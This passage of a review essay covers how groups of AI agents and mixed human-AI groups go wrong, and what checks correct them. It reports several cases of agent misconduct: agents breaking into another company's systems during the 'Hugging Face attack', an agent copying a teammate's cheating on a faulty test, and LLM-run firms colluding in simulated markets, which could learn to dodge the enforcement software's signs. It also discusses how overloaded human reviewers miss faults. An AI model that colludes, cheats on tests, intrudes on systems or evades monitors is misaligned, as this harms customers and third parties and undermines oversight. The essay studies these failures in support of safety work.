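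Some clinical studies already build in this delay. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) analyses seven of them, including one in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of growths in the bowel. In all seven, the clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision, so comparing the studies can't show whether this order is better than showing the advice first.

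The final decisions may still become more alike. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians working alone differed widely in how well they diagnosed the rarest diseases. With AI help, their accuracy ranged from 46.7% to 50%. This helps the patients of the weaker physicians. However, physicians who rely on the same system are probably more likely to make the same mistakes, which reduces the value of a second opinion.

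A hospital could avoid some of this by keeping each physician's first diagnosis and pooling it with the model's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also reports that combining independent human and AI judgments improves accuracy. But asking several physicians about every patient would be expensive. Zöller and colleagues suggest consulting another physician only when the first disagrees with the models or isn't confident. This would save time but miss cases where the physician and the models confidently make the same mistake.

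Having members first judge independently can't remove errors they bring with them. It also slows the group down, which matters if the problem is easy or urgent.

### When members keep their doubts to themselves

Discussion helps only if members who disagree speak up. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models when a correct minority can win over a group. When an agent disagrees with the majority it sees, it publicly agrees anyway with probability $c$. If it publicly agrees, it also adopts the majority's answer privately with probability $a$. An agent that states its own view may reconsider when it sees others disagree, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly this reconsideration favours the correct answer.

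Suppose nearly everyone is wrong. The few correct agents gain support if corrections outweigh conversions to the wrong answer:

$$(1-c)\gamma > ca$$

Rearranging this gives a critical rate of withholding:

$$c^*=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.6 and $a$ is 0.5, the critical rate of withholding is about 55%. When agents withhold their disagreement 40% of the time, the two sides of the inequality are 0.36 and 0.20, so the correct minority grows. When they withhold it 70% of the time, the two sides are 0.18 and 0.35, so the minority shrinks. If agents never privately adopt what they say in public, $a$ is zero and the minority can recover at any rate of withholding below 100%.

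Mansuri and colleagues tested the model with nine language models on tasks where each agent had only part of the evidence. They compared each agent's public answer with its reply when it was asked separately and told that nobody else would see what it said. Instructions to answer honestly reduced withholding and increased the benefit of discussion, while instructions to value cohesion did the opposite. The predicted pattern also appeared in two of three further sets of tasks, but was unclear in the third.

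The researchers then controlled whether agents withheld disagreement, using four of the models. Making the agents always go along with the majority removed almost all the benefit of discussion. Making them never do so improved only GPT-4o mini, because the other three models already gave much the same answers in public and in private. Encouraging dissent therefore helps little if the members have really changed their minds.

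This was especially a problem with reasoning models. They hid their disagreement less often than other models but privately adopted the majority's answer more often. They also tended to share evidence that supported their own choice and withhold evidence against it. Discussion helped more when reasoning was turned off. In the song experiment, by contrast, reasoning models herded less than others. Reasoning may help an agent discount a popularity count but also help it find reasons to accept a majority's answer. The agents in Mansuri and colleagues' main experiments exchanged answers and single clues in a fixed format, so a freer discussion could turn out differently.

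### A built-in dissenter

A designer can also include a member whose job is to disagree. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested how much one dissenter affects Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. They chose 400 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly with high confidence by itself. They then showed it answers from three other models instructed to argue for the same wrong answer. In another version, one of the three argued for the correct answer.

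The effect depended on where the other models' answers appeared in the prompt. The table gives the share of questions on which Llama 3.1 8B moved to the wrong answer:

| Where the answers appeared | Three wrong | Two wrong, one correct |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 75.75% | 5.25% |
| As the model's own earlier replies | 97.75% | 24.5% |
| As the output of a tool | 97.75% | 44.25% |

Having one fewer wrong answer explained only part of the improvement. When four models' answers appeared in the user's message and three of them were wrong, Llama 3.1 8B switched to the wrong answer on 12.75% of questions. When the answers appeared as its own earlier replies, it switched on 60.25%. One dissenter therefore gives much less protection if the software presents other agents' messages as the model's own.

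Stating the correct answer without an argument had most of the same effect, so the dissenter seems to help mainly by breaking the group's unanimity around a wrong answer and drawing attention to the correct one, which the model already favoured. A dissenter might help less on a question the model can't answer by itself.

A dissenter was also more reliable than a warning. The best of five warnings told the model to be sceptical of claims about what other models had said, and it cut the rate from 75.75% to 10.75%. But when the prompt asserted a wrong answer without mentioning other models, the same warning cut the rate only from 64% to about 50%.

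All these percentages depend on how Kumarappan and Mujoo measured a change of answer. They ended each prompt with the start of a sentence giving the answer, then checked whether the model's internal activity was closer to the pattern for the wrong answer or the correct one. Without that ending, a dissenter helped less. Among four models answering in the user's message, one correct dissenter lowered the rate from 68% to about 36%.

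In practice, a designer doesn't know which answer is correct, so an appointed dissenter will sometimes argue against a majority that is right. In the version without the ending, a lone wrong dissenter among four models raised the error rate from about 8% to 20%. This harm is smaller than the benefit of a correct dissenter, but it would occur more often if the majority is usually right. If a dissenter lowers the error rate by 32 points when the majority is wrong and raises it by 12 points when the majority is right, appointing one helps overall only if the majority is wrong in more than about 27% of cases. The threshold would differ for other models and questions.

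A single dissenter may also have little effect in a large group. Kumarappan and Mujoo used at most six other models. In De Marzo and colleagues' model with 50 agents, with $\beta$ at 2 and $h$ at 0.1 as before, an agent facing unanimous opposition picks its preferred opinion about 2.7% of the time. With one dissenter among the 49 others, the figure rises only to about 3.1%. A large group of this kind would need many dissenters to raise it substantially.

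Dissent can also help human groups recover from a wrong initial preference, according to research by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) that Mansuri and colleagues cite. But an AI dissenter could make a discussion worse, as Yan and colleagues' contrarian agents did.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a gentler design for groups with senior and junior members. An AI agent in the group chat identifies the majority's opinion, expresses empathy and then raises a mild counterargument. Junior members can also send it private messages, which it rewords and posts as its own. This could let a junior member object without being identified, but it also means the group can't tell how many members share an objection, or whether any do.

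### The levers compared

The table lists evidence for people, AI agents and mixed groups separately. A blank cell means that none of these studies tested the lever on that kind of group.

| Lever | Fault it addresses | Evidence in people | Evidence in AI groups | Evidence in mixed groups | Known cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members with different errors | Correlated errors | Pooling physicians' diagnoses improved accuracy | Pooling models helped, but their errors overlap | Pooled diagnoses beat those of people or models alone | Shared biases remain, and good weights need known answers |
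| Slight randomness | Getting stuck on a poor solution | | Reduced bias in one study, little effect in another | Simple, central bots helped people coordinate | Too much can undo a good solution |
| Sparser connections | Early agreement on a poor answer | Better on hard problems, worse on easy ones | Moderate sparsity worked best in one study, no effect in another | | Good answers spread slowly, and clusters can become insular |
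| AI planner for connections | Failure to cooperate | | | Raised cooperation among people | A wrong goal affects everyone |
| Independent judgment first | Herding behind early opinions | Networks that grew denser over time could beat fixed ones | Isolated agents often beat debating copies | Clinical studies used it without comparing other orders | Takes time and leaves shared errors in place |
| Built-in dissenter | Conformity to a wrong majority | Dissent can help groups recover | Large effect on a small model in scripted tests | Contrarian agents harmed discussion | Can mislead a group that is right |

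## Checks, rules and evaluation at the level of the group

Even a group with well-chosen members and connections will sometimes go wrong. An organisation can put a person in a position to catch the group's mistakes. It can also penalise agents that break rules, and test the whole group before relying on it.

### Gatekeepers and supervisors

Hemmatian and colleagues describe two roles a person can have alongside a group of AI agents. A gatekeeper decides what goes into and out of the group, such as documents, messages and payments. A supervisor checks the agents' work for errors.

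Suppose a charity uses AI agents to score grant applications and write to the applicants. A gatekeeper chooses which sources the agents can read and approves each email before it goes out. The gatekeeper could stop an agent from sending an applicant's bank details to a stranger, but might never learn that the agents had scored an application wrongly. A supervisor who rescored the applications could find the mistake, but wouldn't see an email that the agents hadn't submitted for checking.

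The better position therefore depends on which failure would do the most harm. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents could have submitted correct answers while breaking into another company's systems, so a supervisor who checked only the answers would have missed the attack. A gatekeeper who controlled what agents could send through the software service might have prevented it. In the AI consultancy, the plan for the bank was itself harmful, and a gatekeeper who checked only where it was going would have let it through.

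Gatekeeping also slows a group and can narrow the range of information it receives. If the charity's gatekeeper admits only familiar sources, the agents' judgments may become more alike. Hemmatian and colleagues offer these contrasts as predictions to test, not as findings.

### What one reviewer can check

Supervision gets harder as the number of agents grows. In this invented example, each agent produces 12 pieces of work a day, and one piece in 20 has a serious fault. A proper check takes five minutes per piece and finds 90% of these faults. One reviewer checks for up to six hours a day, picking pieces at random if there isn't time for all of them.

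| Agents | Pieces of work a day | Time needed to check everything | Share the reviewer can check | Faulty pieces a day | Faulty pieces that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 5 hours | 100% | 3 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 240 | 20 hours | 30% | 12 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 100 hours | 6% | 60 | 56.8 |

The reviewer finds about three faults a day no matter how many agents there are. With 100 agents, the reviewer would have to spend just 18 seconds on each piece to look at everything.

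Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, review research on such problems in healthcare, journalism and other fields. They warn that people who oversee many agents may come to approve work without evaluating it, and that detailed explanations can make this worse by giving an overloaded reviewer more to read. They also note that one agent's output often becomes another's input. If ten agents copy a wrong figure from a shared file, the reviewer has to trace the error to its source as well as correct ten documents.

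A random sample is still useful for finding common faults. If 5% of all work is faulty, a reviewer who checks 72 pieces has about a 96% chance of finding at least one fault that day, and can then stop the agents and look for the cause. If only one piece in 1,000 has a certain fault, the chance is about 6%. Sampling can reveal a habit that many agents share, but it gives little protection against a rare and disastrous act.

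Another option is for the agents to handle routine cases and pass doubtful ones to a human reviewer. Hemmatian and colleagues call this an escalation funnel. It works only if the agents can detect when they might be wrong, because a case they confidently misjudge never reaches the reviewer. The reviewer also spends the day on the hardest cases, which probably take longer than five minutes each.

### Blame without control

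In the example with 100 agents, about 57 faulty pieces of work go out every day after a person has supposedly supervised them. Elish (2019) calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming them leaves the system unchanged. Hemmatian and colleagues, citing Elish, warn that an organisation can create such a position by asking someone merely to sign off on a system's output.

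A reviewer's formal power to reject work may also mean little in practice. Yasseri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recommends how to divide work among staff. In one arrangement, a manager decides whether to adopt each recommendation. In another, the recommendations take effect by default, and employees must justify any change. The same software has much more influence in the second arrangement. An organisation that wants real supervision has to give the supervisor enough time to check, access to what the agents did, and the authority to stop them without first proving that they are wrong.

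Holding a person accountable can also change how much they rely on the agents. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) examines what allows a team of people and AI to do better than either would alone. Hemmatian and colleagues cite it for the claim that people rely on AI least when the stakes are highest, which may be when AI's consistency would help most. They connect this to unequal accountability, since usually only the person has to answer for the outcome.

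Such caution protects a group only if the person can tell good decisions from bad ones. Suppose agents make 100 yes-or-no decisions and get five wrong. A nervous reviewer reverses 90% of the wrong decisions but also 10% of the right ones. The group ends up with ten wrong decisions instead of five.

Hemmatian and colleagues also cite a warning from Gonzalez and colleagues that people lose trust and shared understanding when they are a minority in a team. A single reviewer among 20 agents is in that position. However, most of the evidence on mixed teams comes from small, short studies, so it is uncertain how supervisors would behave after months in the job.

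### Rules with penalties

If people can't check everything, software can check for some kinds of misconduct and penalise the agents responsible. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulated markets. In each market, two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make, and the price of each product fell as total output rose. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but they could collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on a different product.

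The researchers compared markets with no rules, markets where the firms' instructions included a written ban on collusion, and markets with enforced rules. They ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash both in matched pairs and in mixed ones. They rated collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe):

| Rules | Average collusion rating | Runs with severe collusion |
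|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect on collusion. Pairs of Grok-4 Fast firms colluded less under it, but pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms had a higher average collusion rating than with no rules. Enforcement lowered the average rating in all six pairings of models.

The enforcement software used fixed formulas rather than a language model. It checked the firms' public results for signs of collusion. It first issued a warning, then imposed fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort suspended a firm from the market. Firms that competed again could regain their good standing.

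Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect with a condition for deterrence:

$$pS \geq \Delta\pi$$

Here $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding, $p$ is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, and $S$ is the expected size of that penalty. Suppose colluding earns a firm an extra 100 a round and the penalty is 500. With a 25% chance of a penalty each round, the expected cost is 125 and colluding doesn't pay, but with a 15% chance the expected cost falls to 75 and it does. Breaking a written ban that nobody monitors has an expected cost of zero, so such a ban can restrain only an agent that follows rules for their own sake.

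The software took some action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines in total, so the penalties didn't work by threat alone. Each round, the firms subject to fines also received a notice with their current status and advice on how to recover it. The firms under the written ban received no such notice, so some of the improvement might come from the feedback rather than the fines. Adding markets with the same notices but no fines would separate the two effects.

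It is also unclear how much customers would gain. Total profits were about 16% lower with enforcement than with no rules, but the fines account for some of that drop. The study's ratings measure how far the firms divided the market, not what customers paid.

The researchers' ratings relied on market concentration and specialisation, two of the four signs that the enforcement software looked for. The other two were firms changing their output in the same direction at once, and firms producing nearly the same amounts for several rounds. Firms could learn to avoid these signs but still restrict competition in some other way, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. For example, one condition for relief from a penalty is that the sum of the firms' squared market shares doesn't exceed 0.65. An even split between two firms gives 0.5 and a monopoly gives 1, but one of two firms could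 hold 77% of the market and the condition would still be met. A separate measure that the firms never see, such as the prices buyers pay, would be a better test of whether enforcement had worked.

### Rules that agents make for themselves

Agents can also agree on rules and punish each other. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated a group of agents fishing from a shared lake. Each agent chose how much effort to put into fishing and could pay to punish another. Agents saw how well some of the others were doing and could imitate the successful ones. They also voted on a rule for the whole group. Nobody told them how their catch would affect the lake. A run ended when the fish ran out, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed.

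Gupta and colleagues first used simple programs instead of language models, and cooperation collapsed sooner when they switched off punishment partway through. Hemmatian and colleagues cite the study as evidence that imitation and punishment also sustain cooperation among language-model agents. The experiments with language models didn't fully test this, because they removed voting, information about others' success, or both, but kept punishment available.

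Voting on a shared rule helped most in the fishing game. Groups that had neither voting nor information about other agents' success lasted 16.2 rounds on average, groups with only the information lasted 17.6, and groups with only voting lasted 27.1. The benefit of voting depended on the model. GPT-4o groups that only voted lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups of the other two models averaged 32.3. Imitating others can backfire in this game, since an agent that overfishes looks successful until the fish run out.

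Punishment could do harm if it enforces a bad rule. In a lake where fish reproduced quickly, groups of smaller models that began with principles such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" sometimes caught too little and starved. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 groups also settled early on cautious rules and lasted about 30 rounds, while DeepSeek-R1 groups kept adjusting and often lasted nearly 50.

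Suppose a lake can supply 150 fish a round to ten agents, and each agent needs four fish a round to live. If the group votes for a limit of three, every agent uses up its savings and eventually starves, even though the lake is full of fish. An agent that takes a fourth fish has found a better rule, but the others punish it. Stricter enforcement therefore makes the group less likely to discover its mistake.

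The same deterrence condition therefore applies to good and bad rules. If trying a better practice would gain an agent 20 and the expected penalty is 25, a self-interested agent won't try it. Penalties can also benefit the group while harming outsiders. In the earlier simulation of pricing programs, each program responded to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price, which kept prices high for customers.

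An organisation could reduce this risk by making each rule expire unless someone outside the group renews it, and by regularly running a copy of the group without that rule. It would also need a record of who received penalties and why. The enforcement software in *Institutional AI* keeps such a log, so a reviewer could check whether the agents it penalised had done any harm.

### Telling people which members are AI

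Members can judge a group's opinion better if they know who holds it. Suppose seven comments support a proposal and three oppose it, but four of the supporting comments come from copies of one AI agent. If the copies count as one voice, the split is four to three. Hemmatian and colleagues argue for disclosing which members are machines, because a few well-placed agents can influence a whole group. The experiment with undisclosed contrarian and supportive agents showed that people can't be relied on to identify the machines themselves.

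Disclosure can also make a group work less well, because a label can lead people to trust an agent too little in one setting and too much in another. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, bots lost their advantage in getting people to cooperate when participants knew they were bots. Yasseri and colleagues' review reports that people are more willing to exploit machines than other people, and feel less guilty about it. In the face-judging experiment, an "AI" label made people more likely to defer to advice.

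How an organisation presents an agent can also affect how people judge it. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Cui and Yasseri in which teams worked under managers described as human or AI, and as male, female or of unspecified gender. Participants who didn't receive an award judged female AI managers especially harshly. Giving a disclosed AI manager a woman's name could therefore add a bias that a plain AI label would avoid.

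These effects don't justify hiding agents, since members can't decide how much weight to give an agent they don't know is present. But the effects mean that disclosure needs support from other measures. Yasseri and colleagues cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025) in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they assumed were machines.

Labeling agents only as "AI" also leaves out much of what a member would want to know. Four agents that run on the same model and work for the same company are very different from four independent ones, but they get the same label. Members would be better informed if they knew which model each agent runs on, who operates it and what its instructions are. If some of this is confidential, an outside auditor could still check it.

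### Testing a whole group

Hemmatian and colleagues argue that alignment needs to be assessed at the level of the group. A practical way to do this is to compare the members working alone, their pooled answers, and the group interacting.

Suppose a council wants to use panels of five to decide who receives an emergency grant. It first sets the standard that eligible applicants who write in a second language should be wrongly refused no more often than other eligible applicants. It then tests each person and agent alone on past cases whose correct decisions are known, giving them the same role and time to think as they will have on the panel. Next, it combines their separate answers by majority vote. Finally, it lets the panels discuss the cases before voting.

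The figures below are invented. Each cell gives the wrongful refusal rate for first-language applicants, then the rate for second-language applicants, then the gap in percentage points. For simplicity, people and agents working alone have the same error rates.

| | Three people and two agents | One person and four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average member alone | 20% and 30% (gap 10) | 20% and 30% (gap 10) |
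| Separate answers, majority vote | 8% and 19% (gap 11) | 13% and 23% (gap 10) |
| Panel after discussion | 9% and 20% (gap 11) | 12% and 36% (gap 24) |

The first panel makes fewer mistakes overall but inherits its members' unequal treatment of applicants, with about the same gap. The second panel widens the gap, and the cause is discussion rather than the majority vote. When the same members vote without discussion, the gap is still 10 points. Discussion adds the other 14, so the council should look at what the agents and the person say to each other.

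If the two kinds of applicant are equally common, the average member of the second panel wrongly refuses 25% of eligible applicants and the panel as a whole wrongly refuses 24%. A test of overall accuracy would show almost no change, even though the gap in wrongful refusals between the two kinds of applicant has more than doubled.

The council should then vary how the discussion starts. If the gap is 35 points when the first message recommends refusal and 8 when it recommends approval, recording everyone's judgment before the discussion might solve much of the problem. The council should also test panels of the size it plans to use, because a bias that is moderate in a group of five can be overwhelming in a much larger one. It should try several mixes of people and agents too, since the effect of adding agents may not be gradual. In the road game, people could make up for the crowding caused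 by 10 agents but not by 15.

Beyond final decisions, Hemmatian and colleagues recommend recording how quickly group members agree, how often they make the same errors, and whether their trust in each other matches actual performance. Two panels could have the same error rate even though one corrects mistakes during discussion and the other follows its first speaker. The second panel would be more likely to fail if that speaker were replaced.

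One trial of each arrangement wouldn't be enough. With 100 applicants of each kind, a measured gap of 24 points has a margin of error of about 11 points, even if the decisions are independent. Members of a panel also influence each other from case to case, so the council needs many separate panels. Testing every combination of two sizes, three mixes and three starting points, with 20 panels for each combination, takes 360 panels. If the sizes are five and 15, and people make up 20%, 40% or 60% of the members, that means recruiting 1,440 people. The council could reduce the cost by first running simulations to find the most worrying arrangements, then recruiting people to test only those.

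### Would better training be cheaper?

A developer might reasonably object that training each model to behave well in groups would be cheaper than testing each group. The developer would pay for training once and every copy of the model would benefit, while every organisation that builds a new group would have to pay for its own tests. If training cost $10 million and 1,000 organisations each spent $50,000 on tests, the tests would cost five times as much as the training.

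The comparison of Claude models in AI consultancies gives this argument some support. With the newer model, organisations were nearly as ethical as a single agent, possibly because of extra training. In the coding experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test instead of copying a teammate's cheating. Both results suggest that better models can prevent some group failures without new rules or supervisors.

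But developers have to test groups to find out whether such training works. By late 2026, several had begun to. The consultancy study, mostly by researchers at Anthropic, compared organisations to single agents on the same tasks. Google DeepMind observed 100 agents that could cheat on shared maths problems. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model breaks into systems outside its task, but that test didn't compare a lone agent with one that could contact others. METR and Redwood Research studied the attack afterwards, and the UK AI Security Institute described how a human maintainer had refused harmful code.

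None of the three developers' tests varied how much of the group was human. A model that behaves well among copies of itself might still lead a human majority to defer to it, or might itself give in to people who are wrong.

Training also helps less when the members of a group serve different interests. A developer could train its model not to divide markets, but a seller could choose another company's model that is more likely to do so. A rule that applies to every seller protects customers better than one developer's training of its own model. Copies of a well-trained model can also crowd onto the same road because they reason alike.

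Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using warnings, penalties and recoveries from a governed group as training feedback. The agents might then keep their good habits in groups with no enforcement, or they might learn only to avoid showing the signs that lead to penalties. To find out which, a developer would have to put the trained agents in new groups and judge them by evidence not used in training.
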